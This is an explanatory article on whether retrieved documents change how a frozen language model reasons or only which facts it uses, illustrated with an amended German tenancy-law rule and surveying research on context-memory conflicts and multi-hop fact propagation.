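# Can retrieval update how a frozen language model reasons, or only the facts it can see?

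## What does the question mean, and what would count as an answer?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the network predicts a very large body of text well. A model is *frozen* when its developer has stopped training it and released it with its weights fixed. People may use it for years, but their conversations don't change its weights. Its *training cutoff* is the date after which nothing entered its training data. Laws, software and medical guidance keep changing after that date, while the weights still reflect texts from before it.

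A model's *parametric knowledge*, or memory for short, is what it can produce from its weights (also called parameters) alone. Anything newer has to come from the *context*, the text the model receives as input, which includes instructions, background and any documents placed beside the question. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a system automatically searches a collection of documents for passages that look relevant and adds them to the context before the model answers. A model answers *open-book* when it has such passages in its context and *closed-book* when it doesn't.

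In the simplest version of retrieval, a program adds the retrieved text to the question. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tried this with passages from Wikipedia. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which named the technique, used a more elaborate system and also trained the model to work with the retrieved passages. It already presented retrieval as a way to keep a system's knowledge current, since an operator can replace the document collection with a newer one when the world changes.

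### How weights and context produce an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it and runs the network again. For a question q, a context c and weights θ, the probability of a whole answer made of the tokens a₁ to aₙ is a product:

p(answer | question, context; weights) = p(a₁ | q, c; θ) × p(a₂ | a₁, q, c; θ) × … × p(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, q, c; θ)

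Retrieval changes c but not θ. If the next user asks the same question without the document, the model's output probabilities are the same as they were before retrieval. Making the effect last requires training. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes one method, in which the model with the retrieved evidence in its context serves as a teacher, and a separate memory module learns to shift the model's predictions in the same direction when the evidence is absent. This goes beyond retrieval because it changes the module's weights. For a frozen model with documents in its context, the question can only be about what changes while the documents are there.

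In the formula, the answer's earlier tokens also become part of the input for later ones. A model that writes out intermediate steps therefore extends its own context, and *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long chain of steps before answering, do this at length. If the model restates a new rule in its first step, that rule is available again at the fifth, as is any slip back to the old rule in between.

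Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, uses the term *context-memory conflict* for a case where the context contradicts parametric knowledge, meaning knowledge stored in the model's weights. Experimenters often create such conflicts on purpose. For example, *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) inserts the counterfactual answer "Milan" into the context. The paper calls it copying if the model answers "Milan" from the context, and recalling if it gives the original answer from memory. Neither requires the model to infer anything, and a model could copy new information correctly while still drawing its conclusions from the old information. Augenstein judged in April 2025 that how models use or ignore context was "still poorly understood".

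### Facts, rules and two senses of reasoning differently

A useful answer to this question would help a person decide whether to trust the model's advice about, for example, a law that changed last year. That person needs to know whether the model, with the new law in its context, draws the conclusions that the law supports, and only where the law applies. Two more literal answers don't help with that decision. Retrieval updates nothing in the model, since frozen weights keep it the same function from inputs to outputs, yet it always changes something in the output, since almost any addition to the context shifts some probabilities.

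"Facts" and "reasoning" also overlap. A document store can hold both "The landlord lives in Cologne" and "A tenant may object to a termination by email", and a retriever can find either sentence for a model to repeat. But the second is a rule. In a study letter on formal requirements, Justiz NRW (2010), the justice portal of North Rhine-Westphalia, teaches readers to treat a legal provision as an if-then program. If the law prescribes a form and a declaration lacks it, the declaration is generally void under Section 125 of the Civil Code. Applying such a provision means inferring from one statement (she sent only an email) that another is true (her objection is void). Replacing the rule changes the inference in every case that meets the if-part, including cases nobody has written down. A new rule can therefore be stated as a fact, and anyone who really adopts it will infer differently from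 then on.

A retrieved document can supply a rule as a premise, but a frozen model still has to apply it using the weights it already has. Its ability to match a case to the rule's if-part and draw the then-part comes from training. This suggests two readings of "updating how a model reasons". On the modest reading, the model applies the same ability to a new premise, as when an accountant learns that a tax rate has gone up. On the ambitious reading, the model solves the problem by a different procedure, as when a shopkeeper who has always kept a single list of receipts learns double-entry bookkeeping. The ambitious reading needs its own evidence, because a model could use a new premise without changing its procedure.

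### Five tests on one amended rule

German law allows a residential tenant to object to a termination and demand that the tenancy continue if moving out would be an undue hardship. Until the end of 2024, Section 574b of the Civil Code required the objection to be in writing, with a handwritten signature. Since January 1, 2025, text form has been enough (Deutscher Mieterbund, 2025). Text form means a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it, so an email qualifies. Article 14 of the Bundestag's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), a paperwork-reduction act, made this change by replacing one word in Section 574b, "schriftlich" (in writing), with "in Textform".

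*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a study of how models answer questions about amended German statutes, describes a case whose outcome depends on this change. On February 10, 2025, landlord V gives tenant M notice. M cannot find another home, and on February 20 emails V to object to the termination and explain the hardship. V replies that the objection is formally invalid because no hand-signed letter has arrived. V would have been right under the old wording but is wrong under the new one.

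Suppose a frozen model has the old rule in its memory and the new Section 574b in its context. The easiest task is to restate the new rule by saying what form a tenant's objection must take. The model can pass by copying the answer from the context, so a failure would mean that its memory had overridden the text. Even this task depends on which document the retriever found. The amending act does not contain the full new section, only an instruction to replace one word with another, so a model that has only the act must combine it with the old section from memory. The version that went to the Bundesrat, Germany's upper chamber, also has placeholders for the dates in the transition clauses. The Bundesgesetzblatt (2024), the federal law gazette, has January 1, 2025 in their place.

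The next test is to apply the rule to a case that plainly calls for it, such as deciding whether M's emailed objection was formally valid. The model has to connect the email with "text form", which is defined in another provision, Section 126b. Unless the retriever also fetched that provision, the model has to supply the definition from memory. So even an ordinary application combines a new premise with old ones that remain good law. If the model answers that the objection fails because it was not signed, this is *reversion*, which means reasoning by the older rule although the newer one is in the context.

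*Propagation* also requires using the new rule as a premise and drawing its further consequences correctly. According to Haufe, a German legal publisher, if the termination letter mentioned the right to object, the tenant must object at least two months before the notice period ends, or the landlord may refuse to continue the tenancy for lateness alone. Suppose V's letter did mention this right and the notice period ends on May 31, 2025. It is now April 2, and M has sent nothing except the email of February 20. May V refuse to continue the tenancy on the ground that M objected too late?

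The answer depends on what form the objection must take, which the question does not mention. Under the old rule, the email is void, so M has never objected and V may refuse to continue the tenancy. Under the new rule, the email is valid and M objected more than a month before the deadline. V must then either agree to continue the tenancy or sue for eviction, and in that suit the court weighs M's hardship against V's legitimate interests. A model could restate the new section, confirm that the email was valid, and a few steps later still treat M as having missed the deadline.

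The fourth test concerns *scope*, meaning which cases the new rule governs and which still fall under the old rule or another one. The risk here is that a model applies the new rule too widely. From one amended section, it might wrongly generalise that email now suffices throughout tenancy law. Under Section 568, notice of termination must still be in written form. An email does not meet that requirement, as *Basics of German Residential Tenancy Law*, a guide from before the reform, explains. The Bundestag's act amends separately named provisions, and Section 568 is not one of them.

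| Declaration | Date | Is an email enough? | Governing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's hardship objection | December 20, 2024 | No | Section 574b, old wording |
| Tenant's hardship objection | February 20, 2025 | Yes | Section 574b, new wording |
| The same, under a flat lease signed in 2015 | February 20, 2025 | Yes | New wording; the transition rules on lease form cover only commercial and farm leases |
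| Landlord's notice of termination for a flat | February 10, 2025 | No | Section 568, unchanged |

A single case can involve both scope and propagation. If V gives notice by email and M objects by email, as before, a model that now treats emails as valid in general will accept both declarations and go on to weigh M's hardship. But V's notice is ineffective, and Haufe points out that after an ineffective termination the tenancy continues and the tenant has no need to object. The model would therefore get the case wrong even though it was right about the form of M's objection.

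The hardest test is whether the model can solve a problem by a method it would not otherwise use. Suppose the retrieved document contains, besides the new section, a procedure for working through tenancy files. The procedure is to list every declaration with its sender and date, look up the form the law required for it on that date, strike out the void ones, and only then ask what follows. Without this page, a model might start from the question it received, find the rule on objections and stop there, never examining V's emailed notice. Following the procedure would make it check that notice. The model passes if it works in this order on new files when the page is in its context, and does not do so when the page is absent.

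This last test is awkward to run because the training data may well have included textbooks that teach the method, which careful lawyers have always used in roughly this form. If so, the page mostly brought out a procedure that the weights already supported. Comparing the model's behaviour with and without the page can establish that it would not otherwise use the method. The stronger claim, that it could not otherwise use the method, would also require some reason to think that the method was nowhere in the weights.

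### What accepting a rule commits one to

A model can be faulted for missing the deadline question even though nobody gave it a document about deadlines. The grounds come from *belief revision*, a field between philosophy and computer science that studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs on receiving new information. Its dominant theory is the AGM model of 1985, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, revised July 2026), Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked together on changes in legal codes, so an amended statute is close to the problem from which the theory grew. The theory's purpose was normative. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a response to the lack of principled foundations for judging different revision systems.

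The AGM model represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences K that contains all of its own logical consequences, Cn(K), so K = Cn(K). No real agent has thought of all those consequences, so the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed reading K as the set of sentences that the agent is *committed* to believing, whether or not the agent has them in mind. On this reading, anyone who accepts the new Section 574b, along with the rest of tenancy law and the facts about M, is committed to the conclusion that M's objection was in time. Someone who overlooks that conclusion has failed in performance but is still committed to it.

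Revising K by a new sentence r takes two steps, which the field calls the Levi identity:

K∗r = (K ÷ ¬r) + r

The operation ÷ removes enough from K that the negation of r no longer follows. The operation + then adds r with all its consequences, so that K + r = Cn(K ∪ {r}). The resulting set must contain r (the postulate of success), be closed under consequence, and be consistent if r is. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* summarises a further requirement, that a new belief compatible with the old ones should remove none of them and add only what follows from the combination.

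The tests fit this scheme fairly well. Restating the rule corresponds to success, application and propagation correspond to closure, and scope corresponds to restraint, since the revision has to leave Section 568 in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these models contain no explicit representation of time, so one has to write the dates into the sentences. "Objections need a handwritten signature" has to be removed, but "objections made before January 1, 2025 needed a handwritten signature" contradicts nothing and should stay. The fifth test has no counterpart in the scheme, because the theory specifies which conclusions belong in K but not how anyone reaches them.

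The removal step requires choosing which old belief to drop. Let r be "M's email is a formally valid objection". The old beliefs rule out r through two premises: an objection needs written form, and an email is not written form. Dropping either premise allows r. The legislature intended to drop the first. Dropping the second is equally consistent and gives the same verdict on M's email, but it also makes V's emailed notice valid. Logic alone does not determine which premise to drop, so the AGM model relies on an additional ordering of beliefs by how much they are worth keeping.

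How beliefs depend on one another matters for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob infers the second from the first and his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob no longer does. Two frozen models could differ in the same way. Asked closed-book, both answer that an emailed objection is void, but one bases its answer on the form requirement while the other simply associates emails with invalid objections. When the new section is added to the context, only the first model changes its answer.

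Taken literally, the standard is too high, because it assumes a perfect logical reasoner, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an unrealistic idealization. M needs to draw only the few consequences that a competent legal clerk would draw in a minute. A more serious objection concerns success. A reader sometimes has good reason to reject what a document contains, and some variants of the theory allow for this. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021) describes the standard scenario as one in which the new information is correct beyond doubt and the older beliefs may be outdated. An official, current statute comes close to that, unlike an anonymous web page. The tests are therefore fair only where the document is right and bears on the case, so a model does not fail them by declining to follow a forged statute.

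*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) applies belief revision to *knowledge editing*, which means changing selected weights in a language model so that it gives a new answer about a particular fact. The paper adopts Bayesian epistemology as its gold standard, partly because AGM-style theories handle only full belief, where an agent either believes a sentence or does not. The probabilities in the formula above are graded. A document might raise the probability of the new-rule answer from 5% to 40%, which is a large effect, but the model would still give the old-rule answer more often than not. Reversion is therefore a rate, which has to be measured over many trials. The Bayesian standard can be applied to the pattern of a model's answers whether or not the model has beliefs in the human sense.

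### Why a right answer proves little

"Was M's objection valid?" is a yes-or-no question, so a guess is right half the time. Suppose a test consists of such questions, and the old and new rules disagree on every one. If the model uses the new rule on a share n of the questions, uses the old rule on a share o and guesses on a share g, its expected score is n + g/2. It would be expected to score 40% if it used the new rule on 40% of the questions and the old rule on the rest, but also if it never used the new rule, guessed on 80% and used the old rule on 20%.

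Without any documents, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome on 40% of the questions that Prior and colleagues wrote about recent amendments, but none of its answers earned full marks for legal reasoning. Some of the reasoning was partly correct, since the average mark was about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute the partial success on outcomes to the binary nature of many legal questions. A score below 50% also fits their observation that the models mostly applied the superseded provisions with confidence, which produces wrong answers on questions like these more reliably than guessing does.

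Paired cases are a better test. A model that accepts M's email because it thinks email counts as writing has reached the right verdict by dropping the wrong premise. It would give the wrong verdict if the same email were sent in December 2024, or if V sent one to end the lease. When the correct answers within a pair differ, a model that always gives the same answer gets exactly one right, and a model that guesses at random gets both right one time in four. With five independent variations, the chance of guessing all five correctly is 1 in 32.

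A model may also answer correctly without using the document. The Bundestag passed the amending act on September 26, 2024, five weeks before the November 1 cutoff that Prior and colleagues used, so training data running up to that cutoff could have included reports of the reform before it took effect. An evaluator can control for this by asking each question twice, closed-book (without the document) and open-book (with it), and crediting the document only with the difference. If there is a difference when the model restates the rule but none on the deadline question, retrieval has given the model a fact it can see. If there is also a difference on the deadline question, and the model still treats V's emailed notice as void, it is reasoning from the new rule in the modest sense. Meeting the ambitious sense would require a change in how the model works through the file.

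## Does a model believe the document or its own memory?

Experimenters create a context-memory conflict by taking a question that a model already answers from memory and asking it again with a document in the context that contradicts its answer. The model's adoption rate is the share of questions on which it gives the document's answer, rather than its old answer or a third one. Early experiments found that models often ignored the document, while later ones found that models usually followed it. The results differ largely because the experimenters wrote their documents differently.

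### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced every mention of that answer with another name of the same type. A sentence about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 thus became one about Taiwan. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and summarised the outcome in a *memorization ratio*:

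memorization ratio = old answers / (old answers + document's answers)

Third answers count on neither side, so a low ratio doesn't guarantee a high adoption rate.

They tested versions of T5, an early text-generating model, that they had trained further to answer questions from a retrieved passage. Models trained on Natural Questions, a large question collection, gave the old answer on up to 20% of the altered passages and rarely gave the document's answer more than half the time. Models trained on NewsQA, a collection about news stories, gave the old answer up to 75% of the time. On questions close to the training data, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest version to at least 50% for the largest. But much of this memory came from the extra training. For one model, the ratio was 27% on test questions whose answers had appeared in that training and 1.5% on the rest.

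In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that swapping names made the passages incoherent. In their example, London replaces Washington D.C. in a sentence that still mentions the USA and the Washington Monument. So they asked each model for its answer and the background behind it, picked a rival answer, and had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the rival. They dropped any question on which the model changed its answer even when shown its own background text. The model then chose between its old answer, the rival and "uncertain". The memorization ratio measures how often a model kept its old answer rather than switching to the rival. When the context held two passages supporting the rival and none supporting the old answer, the ratio on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works, was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and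 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2.

The same three models often kept their old answers when Xie and colleagues only swapped names, so how the passage is written does matter. The gap between 75% and 3.7% overstates this effect, because the two studies also used different models, answer formats and questions. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) measured it more cleanly in *Memory vs. Context?*, which tested 31 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. When they replaced a bare false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claim, every model adopted the claim more often. The increase ranged from 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

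Fluent passages that contradict a model's memory are much less persuasive when the context also contains support for the remembered answer. When Xie and colleagues added one agreeing passage to two opposing ones, the memorization ratio rose from 8.9% to 50.3% for GPT-4 and from 3.7% to 30.0% for ChatGPT, but did not change for PaLM 2. This should worry anyone who runs a retrieval system over changing law, because a search for the tenant's right to object will probably return older guides along with the new Section 574b. For a model that remembers the signature requirement, each of those guides counts as an agreeing passage.

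### Confidence and plausibility

Adopting a document's answer helps only when the document is right. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested cases where only the model is right and cases where only the document is. They collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, Olympic records, news and three other subjects, and altered the answer in each document by graded amounts, from slight to absurd. GPT-4o adopted the wrong value on 61% of the questions it had answered correctly by itself, and that year's Claude Opus did so on 31%. When the document was right and the model had been wrong, both adopted the document's value about 90% of the time. Both models therefore followed correct documents more often than incorrect ones, and the difference was much larger for Claude Opus.

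Part of that discrimination came from how realistic the document's value was. GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug used for agitation, was 20 mg, and the reference value was 30 mg. It switched to 30 when the document gave 30 and to 45 when the document gave 45, but it stayed at 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300. The other part came from the model's confidence in its own answer, which Wu and colleagues measured as the probability it assigned to the tokens of its unaided answer. In all six subjects, the model adopted the document's value less often as that probability rose. This probably also contributed to the 90% figure, since a model is likely to have lower confidence in its wrong answers.

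### Facts that change and facts that don't

A careful reader would also consider whether a fact is likely to change. A report that a baseball player has joined a new team is believable, but a report that gives him a new birthplace is almost certainly a mistake. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, built a dataset called WikiRecentChanges to test whether models make this distinction. The facts come from Wikidata, the open database connected to Wikipedia. About 2,350 are stable, such as birthplaces, and about as many changed during 2025, such as team memberships. All but one of the models they tested had a training cutoff before 2025. For each fact, another language model wrote one short paragraph with the true answer and one with a plausible false answer.

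A model should accept true paragraphs about facts that have changed and reject false paragraphs about facts that have not. Qwen-3-8B, a small reasoning model, gave the new answer for 80.5% of the true paragraphs and the false answer for 87.2% of the false ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, the rates were 63.7% and 57.8%. The prompt told both models to evaluate the context critically. Whether a model had already learned the right answer made little difference to how often it accepted the paragraph.

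Wallat and colleagues used a third model to look for where the reasoning went wrong in the models' written traces. Given false paragraphs about stable facts, Qwen-3-8B mentioned a conflict in only 17% of its traces, although it had answered half of those questions correctly without the paragraph. GPT-OSS-120B's traces discussed whether the fact could change in 79% of cases, but used this to decide the answer in only 3.5%. Asking it to pay special attention to changeability raised the share of traces about changed facts that used such reasoning from 20% to 61%. Its correct answers on those facts rose from 63.7% to 74.5%, but its false answers on stable facts barely changed, from 57.8% to 57.5%. The stable group includes some facts that can change, such as religion and political party, but birthplaces, places of death and parents make up a large part of it.

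Models mostly accept genuine updates, which is reassuring for a new statute. But they accept a false birthplace in much the same way, so acceptance doesn't show that a model has recognised that the law has changed.

### What the task asks for

Most of these experiments ask the model a question without saying which source it should use. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the knowledge fixed and varied the task. They first identified each model's beliefs, counting an answer only if the model gave it under several paraphrases and rejected the alternative. They then prepared three kinds of passage. If a model answers that the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, came from an asteroid impact, one passage gives the same cause, one gives a plausible alternative such as the gravity of Mars, and one gives an implausible cause, a dance party.

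With these passages they set five kinds of task:

- copy out the sentence that answers the question
- answer from the passage alone
- answer from memory alone, with the passage as a distraction
- combine passage and memory and report both views
- answer from two conflicting passages, as in ordinary RAG

Conflict between the passage and memory hardly affected copying in any of the six models, but it did hurt the other tasks. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, got 89.2% of the memory-only questions right with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On passage-only questions, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with the implausible passage than with the agreeing one. The passage therefore influenced GPT-5.2 when it was told to ignore the passage, and its memory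 influenced it when it was told to ignore its memory, and a copying test would have missed both failures.

A grader model's memory can also bias the scoring. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o, used as a grader, sometimes marked answers that were faithful to the passage as wrong because they contradicted its own memory. To avoid this, they used multiple-choice questions for the non-copying tasks.

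*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that the literature looks contradictory because it mixes three situations. Whether a model believes a document or its own memory should depend on the document's quality when the model simply sees one document, on the model's certainty when it must also consider its own answer, and on the task when the task specifies a source. To test this, Jeripity Venkata wrote a one-sentence false answer to each of 450 PopQA questions, whose subjects ranged from obscure to famous. In one setup, the false sentence preceded the question. In another, the model answered first and then read, in a later turn, that a new source disagreed. On 100 questions, he also told the model which source to use.

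| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

The figures show how often each model adopted the false sentence. The subject's fame made almost no difference in the first column, except for Llama, but a large difference in the second, where Claude adopted the false answer for 95% of the most obscure subjects and 72% of the most famous, and Llama for 85% and 54%. Telling GPT-5.5 what it had said, without including the earlier turn, left its adoption rate at 98%. DeepSeek's 53% needs careful interpretation because it gave neither answer about a quarter of the time in that condition.

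The experiment supports the claims about certainty and instructions. It doesn't test the claim about document quality, which rests on the older studies, because every document was a single assertive sentence. The results for OpenAI's models in Jeripity Venkata's last column look much better than the 33.7% that Sun and colleagues report for GPT-5.2, but the two studies used different models and different distractions. A sentence naming a random director, with a warning that the document may contain errors, is easier to set aside than a passage arguing for a credible rival.

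The wording of the question can outweigh every other factor in whether a model follows the document or its memory. Fouilhé and colleagues stated a false capital and then asked for the capital in different ways. Qwen3-14B never gave the capital it remembered when asked an ordinary question, but it did so 95% of the time when completing a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of". They fed all models raw text and allowed only ten tokens for the answer, so reasoning models had no room to reason. Still, the rate at which a model adopts a document's claim means little unless the prompt is also reported.

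### How far should a document move a model?

Bayes' rule gives an ideal to compare with. In terms of odds it reads:

odds of new to old answer, after reading = odds before reading × strength of the document

The strength of a document's evidence is how many times more likely such a document would be if the new answer were right than if the old one were. Suppose it is 20, and a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 for the old answer. The odds for the new answer go from 1/99 to 20/99, a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. If another model starts at only 60 to 40 for the old answer, its odds for the new one go from 40/60 to 800/60, a probability of about 93%. Both models weigh the document the same way, but the first still mostly gives the old answer because its starting odds favored that answer more strongly.

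Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure the effect of a document differently. Their *persuasion score* is the distance between the model's answer probabilities before and after reading:

persuasion score = sum over answers a of p(a | document, question) × log [ p(a | document, question) / p(a | question) ]

With natural logarithms, the document above scores 0.33 on the first model and 0.63 on the second, although its strength in Bayes' sense is 20 for both. The score therefore depends on the model's prior belief as well as the document. Averaging the score over many documents gives a *susceptibility score* for the subject of the question. In the one model examined closely, familiar subjects had lower susceptibility scores.

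Several of the experiments record only the model's most probable answer, so a 17% probability counts as never and a 93% probability counts as always. Under this measure, a document of strength 20 should overturn every answer the model holds at odds below 20 to 1, or about 95% confidence, and no others. The adoption rate would then be the share of questions the model answers with less confidence than that.

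The measured effects are in the direction this picture implies. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, models adopt a document's answer less often when they are more confident in their own. They also adopt implausible answers less often, as they should, because an implausible value, such as a dose of 300 mg, is more likely to be a misprint. Jeripity Venkata finds that once a model has given its own answer, its odds of adopting the document's answer drop by 31% to 40% with each roughly 2.7-fold increase in the subject's Wikipedia page views. But Fouilhé and colleagues found a clear link between familiarity and adoption in only 17 of their 31 models, and none in Qwen3-32B, the largest.

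The effects are too large to explain well as the model weighing the sentence as evidence against its memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the claim in a single false sentence for 99% of even the most famous subjects. If it held a typical famous fact at odds of 99 to 1, the sentence would have to count for more than 99 to 1 as evidence, which is far too much for one unsourced sentence. A better explanation is that the model took the sentence as a premise for its answer. When told to use its own knowledge, with the same sentence still in context, it went back to the remembered answer in most cases, so that answer was still available.

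Results with balanced evidence also fit this account poorly. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, going from one passage on each side to two on each side raised ChatGPT's memorization ratio from 43.0% to 63.3% and GPT-4's from 65.4% to 75.4%, although the two sides should cancel out in both cases. The added passages may not have been equally strong, which would explain some of the increase. A difference in strength can't explain the "Of course" result, because those two words provide no evidence about capitals.

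### An adopted answer is not yet a premise

In nearly all of these experiments, the document states or directly argues for the answer that counts as adoption, so a model can score perfectly by copying. One result from Xie and colleagues goes beyond copying. Using yes-or-no questions that require several facts, they split the passage ChatGPT had relied on into its separate facts and left the opposing passage whole. All the information was still there, but ChatGPT now had to combine it, and in 38.2% of cases it switched to the whole passage.

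A typical conflict experiment on the new Section 574b would count "text form" as adoption and leave the question of M's deadline untested.

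## Does an accepted fact carry through several steps of reasoning?

To test propagation, an experimenter needs a question whose answer depends on both the new fact and other facts, such as "Where was the spouse of the current UK Prime Minister born?" In September 2025, a model that had just read that Keir Starmer was prime minister still had to identify his wife and then her birthplace. A model that started from Rishi Sunak would give the birthplace of Sunak's wife instead. Researchers call such questions multi-hop, with one hop for each fact in the chain.

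### Supplying the facts a model lacks

*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACK, a benchmark with 500 problems of this kind in each of three domains. Each Wikidata problem requires chaining two to six facts as they stood in September 2025. The coding problems require a Python program that uses particular library functions, and the facts are the correct ways to call those functions. In the math problems, the facts are steps of the solution, such as which equation to subtract from which.

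In the experiment, the model first answers a separate question about each fact ten times. A fact counts as known if the correct answer is the most frequent one. The model then solves the whole problem, once closed-book and once with the facts it didn't know added after the question. The added facts therefore differ from model to model.

Feng and colleagues report three scores: how often the final answer is right, how often the written reasoning entails every fact the problem needs, and how often both are true. GPT-5-mini did most of the judging. It also judged whether programs would pass their tests, because the software for running the tests caused problems. The table gives the joint score, in percent, for five of the eight models.

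| Model | Wikidata: closed-book | Wikidata: with its missing facts | Wikidata: with missing facts from all 500 questions | Code: closed-book / with facts | Math: closed-book / with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 18.7 / 18.1 | 34.8 / 33.4 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5 | 83.6 | 22.2 | 17.4 / 18.3 | 48.3 / 49.2 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3 | 77.7 | 51.5 | 27.2 / 27.8 | 68.8 / 70.7 |
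| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 35.9 / 36.8 | 79.3 / 86.4 |
| o4-mini | not tested | 79.6 | 78.2 | not tested / 40.6 | not tested / 87.2 |

On the Wikidata questions, the Qwen and GPT models reasoned from the new facts. GPT-4.1-mini lacked at least one fact in 363 of the 500 problems, and its share of right answers on those rose from 35.4% to 95.3% when it was given the missing facts. A model could answer some of these problems without following the chain, because when the missing fact is the last one, the sentence that supplies it also contains the final answer. But the joint score, which also requires the model to write out the chain, rose from 7.3% to 74.8% on the same problems.

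Llama-3.2 11B lacked a fact in 431 of the problems, and supplying it barely helped. Qwen-3 1.7B, with less than a sixth of the parameters, had no difficulty using facts supplied in the same kind of sentence. The failure therefore seems specific to the Llama models or to how they respond to this prompt.

Most of the weak result in the code column is not a failure of retrieval. The two GPT models lacked a fact in only 119 of the 500 coding problems, so in the other 381 there was nothing to add. On those 119, GPT-4.1-mini's joint score was 34.5% closed-book and 39.5% with the facts, and o4-mini's was 45.0% with the facts. The error margins were more than eight points. Many programs also failed for reasons unrelated to the facts, since a program can call every function correctly and still have a bug. Over all 500 problems, 77.0% of o4-mini's programs used every required function correctly, but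 only 40.6% passed both tests. GPT-4.1-mini had nearly the same gap closed-book, 71.9% against 35.9%.

### Do added facts make a model worse?

Feng and colleagues say in their abstract that giving a model updated facts can make it perform worse than giving it none, and that the damage grows with the number of facts. When they simply added the facts a model was missing to the question, the joint score fell in 5 of 21 comparisons, by at most 1.6 points, and all five drops were within the error margins. More elaborate methods did cause clear losses. A system that splits the question into sub-questions and looks up a fact for each one lowered Llama-3.2 11B's joint score on math from 34.8% to 20.3%. That is a reason to distrust the system, but it doesn't show that correct facts do harm.

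The second claim holds for the Qwen models on Wikidata questions. When the missing facts of 10, 100 and 500 questions were mixed together, Qwen-3 1.7B's score fell from 83.6% to 59.3%, 46.7% and 22.2%, still well above its closed-book 4.5%. The GPT models hardly changed, and on code and math the number of facts made little difference to any model when the facts were simply added. Nearly all of the extra sentences concern other questions and are therefore irrelevant, so the drop is better described as distraction than as conflict. It still matters for retrieval, since searching a large document collection returns many irrelevant passages.

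There is another reason to doubt that TRACK measures conflict at all. The first-stage prompt tells the model to make an educated guess and always name something. TRACK then treats a model that names Rishi Sunak ten times, and so has a contrary belief, the same as one that names ten different people and has no real belief. It counts both as lacking the fact and calls the correct answer conflicting knowledge for both. The figures therefore can't distinguish reversion to an older fact from ignorance.

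*MIRAGE* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) separates supplied facts that contradict what a model knows from those that are new to it. The benchmark has 2,639 multi-hop questions with contradicting facts and 461 with new ones. When models were asked how likely an answer was to be true, their estimates clustered near 1 for the questions with contradicting facts and near 0 for those with new facts. The questions with new facts are about invented countries, such as the capital of "Fyldros", which makes the two groups easier to separate than they would be with real news.

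### How errors add up along a chain

Suppose that a model uses each fact correctly 95% of the time, provided it has used the earlier ones correctly. For a chain of four facts:

P(whole chain correct) = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

With six facts the result is about 74%. To get 95% of four-fact chains right, the model would need about 98.7% on each fact. Multiplying the rates doesn't assume independent errors, because each one is the success rate given that the earlier steps were correct. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, GPT-5.5 adopted the single sentences 98% of the time. If it used new facts as premises just as reliably, it would still get about one four-fact chain in thirteen wrong.

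When GPT-4.1-mini was given the facts it was missing, its reasoning entailed every needed fact on 71.5% of the Wikidata problems, which have four facts on average. Reversing the same arithmetic gives about 92% per fact. Qwen-3 1.7B's 87.2% corresponds to about 97% per fact. These conversions are rough because the chains range from two to six facts and some facts are harder than others.

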